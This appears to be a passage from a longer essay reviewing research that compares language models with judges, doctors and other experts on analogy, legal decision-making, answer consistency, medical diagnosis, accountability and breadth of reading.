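A model might learn general habits from mathematics, such as splitting a problem into parts or going back to check for errors, and then apply them to law or medicine. OpenAI's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, makes a claim of this kind in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. The team says it preferred general techniques to specialised ones, and the page presents the result as progress on tasks that are hard to verify. Sequoia is an investment firm, and the page includes no experiments on other fields. An olympiad proof is also much easier to judge than a legal ruling, because trained markers usually agree on whether a proof is complete.

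*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Maggie Huan and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning. For most of those that had improved at mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other fields. The researchers then trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone in two ways. When it learned by reinforcement, the improvement carried over fairly well, but when it learned by imitating worked solutions, it often lost general ability. So the training method seems to matter at least as much as the subject.

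Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on six kinds of problem. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when trained on a different field, but they needed direct training to improve at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables. The researchers link this difference to pre-training data, where the first three fields are common and the others are rare. Halakhah and Islamic law are also rare compared with mathematics, so if this pattern holds, a model would need direct training in them too.

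Both studies had to use questions that someone could mark. The results can show that skill carries over from one field with checkable answers to another, which is encouraging for questions whose answers follow from existing rules, such as the one about the new fish's roe. But they leave open whether a model gets better at deciding which feature of an old case should govern a new one. The same limit applies to the finding that reasoning models' scores fell less on altered medical exams, since those questions also had answer keys.

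Developers could try to supply the missing practice by having jurists score a model's arguments. The model would then learn what those jurists find convincing. This could help if they reward arguments that include their own weak points and leave open questions open. If they mostly reward conclusions they already favour, the model will learn their school's answers and present them as reasoning.

A proof checker avoids this difficulty because it can reward a correct proof of a problem that nobody has solved. This lets a model practise beyond what people already know. Proofs are harder to judge without such a tool. In *Our First Proof submissions*, published in February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had tried ten research problems that called for complete written arguments, and that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

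Training on checkable problems can also make a model less willing to abstain, as it did with Tülu 3. On an Erdős problem, always trying for an answer costs a few hundred dollars, because the checker rejects bad proofs. An open question of law has no such checker, so a model that always tries for an answer will give a ruling even though the law is unsettled.

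## How does a model's reasoning from incomplete evidence differ from a person's?

When an answer can't be checked, anyone who uses it has to rely on the judgement of the person or model that gave it. Researchers have compared the judgement of models and people by giving both the same puzzles, court cases and medical cases. Judges and doctors contradict one another and sometimes themselves, so people are an imperfect standard for models.

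### Analogies in an unfamiliar alphabet

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2023) compared GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, with university students on several kinds of analogy. The tasks included letter puzzles such as "If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* change to?" Most people answer *i j k m*, because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet. Other tasks used number grids, word analogies, and short stories that shared a plot but not a subject. GPT-3 did as well as the students or better on most of the tasks, but the students were better at matching stories by cause and effect, the task closest to comparing legal cases.

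*Response* (2023) argued that these methods could not establish that GPT-3 was reasoning about a new kind of problem, since it might have learned from similar puzzles. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested this objection in 2024 by changing the order of the alphabet. Suppose *e* and *m* swap places, so that *m* follows *d* and *e* follows *l*. If *a b c d* changes to *a b c m*, then *i j k l* should change to *i j k e*. Using the ordinary alphabet would give *i j k m* instead. People's scores stayed high with the altered alphabets, while those of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply.

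In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), Webb and colleagues replied that the altered puzzles also require counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models do badly. GPT-4 could solve the puzzles when it could write and run a short program. On this account, the model had found the right relation but failed to apply it, much as GPT-4 could state the rules of base 9 and still add wrongly. A user who sees only the wrong answer can't tell whether the model failed to find the relation or failed to apply it.

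GPT-6 Astra wrote similar programs for itself in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, so current models may have largely overcome this weakness. However, there seem to be no available results for these models on the altered alphabets.

Lewis and Mitchell also found, more importantly for law, that rearranging the answer choices in the story puzzles changed the GPT models' choices but not people's. *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (2024) used puzzles that linked the meanings of words to strings of letters and symbols. The best models matched people in several versions, but irrelevant words affected the two groups differently. All these puzzles have an intended relation to find, whereas a jurist using *qiyas* has to choose between several relations that fit the old cases equally well. No experiment here compared people and models on that kind of choice.

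### Precedent and sympathy

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 31 American federal judges up to 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real war crimes case. The judges received one of four versions of the file, in which the precedent either supported or went against the lower court's decision and the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, a difference with no legal relevance. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the lower court differed by 45% between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would influence the judges more than the defendant would.

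Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to GPT-4o and got the opposite result. The model's decisions depended strongly on the precedent and not on sympathy for the defendant. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) had found the same pattern in 91 students at elite American law schools.

Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. In one attempt, they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in another they told it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude drafted and the two researchers edited, attributes this to the model's architecture. The experiment can't show that, because different training might have changed the result with the same architecture.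 GPT-4o's training data may also have included descriptions of the 2016 study that indicated which details the study's designers considered irrelevant.

Posner and Saran lean towards thinking GPT-4o was a worse judge than the professionals, because a human judge can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. Norton and Rapoport (2025) recount another of Posner and Saran's arguments, that if GPT-4o decides like a law student, and law students are worse judges than professionals, then GPT-4o is worse too.

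The argument from students is weaker than it looks, because judges could be better than students overall and still be worse at ignoring a defendant's charm. Judges are presumably better at many things the experiment did not test, such as running a trial or assessing a witness. Spamann and Klöhn also found that the judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's character. If the judges were softening the law for the sake of justice, they did not tell the parties, who then had no chance to respond.

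But Spamann and Klöhn describe the precedent as weak, so following it closely was not obviously correct either. Norton, a bankruptcy judge, says she applies binding law even when she dislikes the result, and may then urge the higher court to reconsider. Posner and Saran think the question may depend less on progress in AI than on old disputes about what judges are for.

Later experiments also make it less certain that sympathy sways judges. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann et al. (2021) tested 299 judges in seven countries on a similar appeal. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 American federal judges a case about a car accident.

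| Study | Who decided | Effect of the law or precedent | Effect of sympathy or the defendant's character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spamann and Klöhn | 31 judges | None detectable | Large |
| *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* | 91 law students | Strong | None found |
| Posner and Saran | GPT-4o | Strong | None found |
| Spamann et al. | 299 judges | Barely detectable | Estimated to be larger than the precedent's |
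| Klerman and Spamann | 61 judges | Weak evidence at best | None found |

The repeated finding is that law and precedent influence judges less than lawyers expect. The large effect of sympathy comes from 31 people.

### Newer models on the bench

Posner and his collaborators later gave the car accident case to newer models, including GPT-5, and asked them to decide which state's law applied, under either a fixed rule or a looser standard. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the models applied the law consistently and without mistakes, while the judges reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. Under a standard, however, some departures from the expected result may reflect discretion rather than error.

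In a broader comparison, Katz and Zamir (2026, *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*) collected about 50,000 decisions on six invented disputes from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, laypeople and legal professionals. People weighed the legal rule against the justice of the case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice. Asking them to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less rigid, so their formalism is less fixed than the experiment with GPT-4o suggested.

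The same contrast appears in contracts. *AI and the Law*, which summarises this line of research, reports that people sometimes give up a contractual right or share a loss when the other party suffers real hardship. GPT-4o almost never chose to share the loss, and treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally correct.

Models respond to some circumstances that should not matter. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested the *halo effect*, in which one good feature, such as a prestigious job, improves people's overall opinion of someone. This effect was smaller in models than in people, but the models showed more of the *virtuous victim effect*, the tendency to think someone morally better because another person has wronged them. In *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, by Sun, Zappala and colleagues, three models repeated a mock-jury experiment and voted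 guilty 21% of the time, compared with 49% for people. The models were more consistent than the human jurors but shared some of their biases.

The order of the evidence and having to give an interim opinion can both bias human judges. A study by the psychologist Andy Wills found both biases in GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, though less in the newer model.

The appeals and contract disputes all supplied a rule to follow. When no rule applies, a formalist may apply the nearest one, as RavGPT did with the rules on priests' marriages. A model that followed every rule correctly in the accident case could still do the same when asked about cultured beef.

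### The same question twice

In 2024, Kevin Newsom, an American appeals judge, considered whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Dictionaries did not help much, so he asked ChatGPT what the word ordinarily means. He reasoned that a model trained on millions of texts might reflect how people use words. The answer did not decide the case, and he thinks judges should not ask a model for the final ruling.

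Carissa Chen, then a fellow at Harvard Law School, tested whether models are consistent enough for even this limited use. Harvard Law School reports that she put 100 questions from past disputes about the meaning of legal texts to 16 commercial models, in more than 800,000 queries. The same product could answer a question differently a few months later. Irrelevant remarks also affected the answers. For example, telling a model that red is the best colour in the world changed its answer on whether a tomato is a vegetable.

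*Prompting from the bench* (2025) similarly found that models' judgements of ordinary meaning changed with the phrasing of the question and with the model's family and size. The models' judgements tracked people's only for certain models and phrasings.

Katz and Zamir found that models' decisions vary far less than people's. But a model that decides the same file the same way almost every time can still change its answer when someone adds a stray sentence or the company updates the product. Someone who repeats a question ten times in one afternoon learns little about whether such changes would alter the answer.

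Asking one model the same question repeatedly also doesn't reveal what another model would answer. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner describes a test in which models advised a company whether to break a contract. On the same facts, GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Rizner works for a company that sells legal software, but the gap is too large to be noise. Someone who used just one of these models would conclude that the answer was clear.

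Chen argued that people, unlike the models, would give the same answer about the tomato six months later. She did not measure this, and though it is plausible for tomatoes, it is less true of professional judgement. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another in the same court to 88%.

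Experts also contradict themselves. Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron (2006) showed each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier, but said the pair came from a famous mistaken identification. Four of the five no longer called it a match. The group was tiny, but as with the models, information that should not have affected the answer changed it. What the examiners were told was, however, more persuasive than a remark about the colour red.

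*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared sentencing by 123 retired judges with sentencing by GPT, Gemini and Claude in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The judges' sentences varied much more than the models'. Every model's sentences were also closer to the judges' average than a typical judge's were, which the study takes as a sign that models can sentence more accurately.

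That last step is doubtful. Suppose five judges give sentences of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years. The average is 8 years, and the judges' sentences differ from it by an average of 2.4 years. A program that always answers 6 is only 2 years away, so it counts as more accurate than the judges, although it is always too lenient by this measure. The average may also be wrong. If all the judges share a prejudice, a model that matches their average will reproduce it.

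Consistency is useful when two defendants have done the same thing, but less so on an open question, where disagreement between judges gives appeal courts and later critics competing answers to examine. If every court relied on the same model, its first answer could become the rule without anyone having argued the other side.

Chen suggests using the inconsistency. If many models agree under many wordings, as they do that a car is a vehicle, the meaning is probably clear, though the models could share a mistake. If they disagree about whether a child's toy car is a vehicle, the rule may leave that question open. This approach would address a concern in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) that asking a model for the ordinary meaning of a word assumes there is a single correct one.

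### Asking before deciding

A person with incomplete evidence can often get more of it. Whether a question is worth asking depends on what the answer could change. In an invented example, a doctor is choosing between penicillin and a slightly inferior drug. One patient in ten is allergic to penicillin. Giving penicillin to an allergic patient does 50 units of harm, and giving anyone the inferior drug does 2. The expected harm of each course is

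$$\text{penicillin: } 0.1 \times 50 = 5 \qquad \text{inferior drug: } 2 \qquad \text{ask first: } 0.1 \times 2 + c$$

where $c$ is the cost of asking. If that cost is 0.1, asking first brings the expected harm down to 0.3, far below either guess.

Paul Hager, Friederike Jungmann and colleagues (2024) tested open models on the records of 2,400 real hospital patients who had one of four common causes of abdominal pain. Given all the relevant information, doctors correctly diagnosed 89% of a sample of these patients, and the best model 73%. The models did even worse when they had to request each examination and test, and they did not reliably follow the guidelines on what to check. The models were built on Llama 2 and are now very old.

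In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tao Tu, Mike Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) tested AMIE, a system that Google trained for medical conversations. Actors played patients in 159 scenarios and consulted either AMIE or one of 20 primary care doctors by typed chat. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate. It did about as well when working from the doctors' transcripts as from its own, so the doctors had asked for roughly the right facts, and AMIE's advantage was in interpreting them. However, the doctors rarely use typed chat for consultations, and they couldn't see or hear the patient.

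Ordinary users do not answer questions as helpfully as trained actors. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them to work out what might be wrong and where to seek help. Given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used whatever source they normally would. Users often left out details, which did not reliably come out later in the conversation. Part of the gap arose because people failed to act on correct suggestions. The study did not include doctors for comparison.

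Doctors' questioning is not ideal either. Naykky Singh Ospina and colleagues (2018) analysed 112 recorded consultations and found that clinicians invited patients to explain their concerns in only 36%. When clinicians interrupted the patient's explanation, they did so after a median of 11 seconds. A chatbot could easily ask patients about their concerns and wait for them to finish.

AMIE and Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator were both designed to gather evidence. The five chatbots in Sadi and colleagues' test had no such preparation, and they answered most of the incomplete questions, usually without marking their guesses. In Kim and colleagues' altered cases, where physicians outscored models, the physicians also had to recognise when to seek more information, so the two results are consistent. The difference may therefore depend more on what developers train a model to do than on a limit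 to what it can learn.

### Seeing the person

A doctor who examines a patient has evidence that may never be recorded in the file. Ann Van den Bruel and colleagues (2012) tested how useful such evidence is in a study of 3,890 children seen by Belgian primary care doctors. The doctors recorded their clinical assessment and, separately, whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong. They judged 3,369 of the children not to be seriously ill, but six of those later went to hospital with a serious infection. Acting on gut feeling could have caught two of the six, but would also have raised 44 false alarms. The feeling often came from the child's general appearance and breathing, or from a parent's worry that this illness was different.

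Some of that could go into a record if somebody thought to write it down, and a model that accepts video might detect some of it. The study shows that seeing the patient can add real but imprecise information.

Seeing a person can also mislead. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues studied how New York judges, who saw defendants in court, decided whom to release before trial. The researchers estimated that a program using only data from the files could have reduced crime by people on release by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. What the judges learned from seeing the defendants seems to have made their predictions worse on average. The program was a statistical predictor, not a language model, and predicting crime is only part of a judge's task.

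The judges in the war crimes experiment never met the defendant, so the sympathy that influenced them came from the written description in the case papers. A model had access to the same description.

### Answering for the outcome

A human judge faces appeal and criticism, and a doctor may have to explain a death to a family. Rabbi David Cohen's demand that a rabbi take responsibility for his answer assumes that this kind of accountability matters. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, a review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999), found that accountability improves thinking only under particular conditions. People think more carefully if they know in advance that they will have to justify themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know. If they know what the audience wants, they tend to move towards it, and if they have already committed themselves,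 they tend to defend what they did. Responsibility could therefore make a jurist more careful, or lead him to forbid something because nobody will blame him for forbidding it.

Posner gives a different reason for wanting a person to decide close cases: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." This reason doesn't depend on the person being more accurate. People can question a judge, vote for someone who will appoint different ones, and hold her to her reasons in the next case. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) makes the related point that a legitimate act of legal interpretation takes more than producing words.

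Posner also objects that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. The same objection applies to the judges who left the defendant's character out of their written reasons. But an investigator can rerun a model with one detail changed to find out whether the detail mattered, as in these experiments, which isn't possible with a judge who remembers the first hearing.

### Breadth of reading

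No jurist or doctor can read as much as a model has. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues (2024) tested whether this helps with new findings. They made a second version of each of a set of recent study summaries, changing the result, and asked experts and models to pick the real one. Experts were right 63% of the time, while models averaged 81%.

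The researchers counted the version to which a model gave the higher probability as its choice, instead of having it write an answer. In the test on Classical Chinese, too, a model's probabilities contained information that was missing from its written replies. When Luo and colleagues removed the background and methods and left only the sentences with the results, the models did much worse, so the models had been using the whole summary and not just odd wording in the altered sentence.

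Choosing between two results is easier than proposing one. A model that chooses the more probable text should do best when a finding fits the pattern of earlier research. The trial that overturned the early advice on steroids for COVID-19 did not fit that pattern. A model trained on everything available in February 2020 would have been trained on mostly the same discouraging studies that Russell and colleagues read.

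Posner argues that models learn the "official story", the reasoning judges put in their opinions, without the motives and pressures behind it. If judges often leave out their real reasons, as those in the 2016 experiment apparently did, a model would not find them even by reading every opinion ever published.
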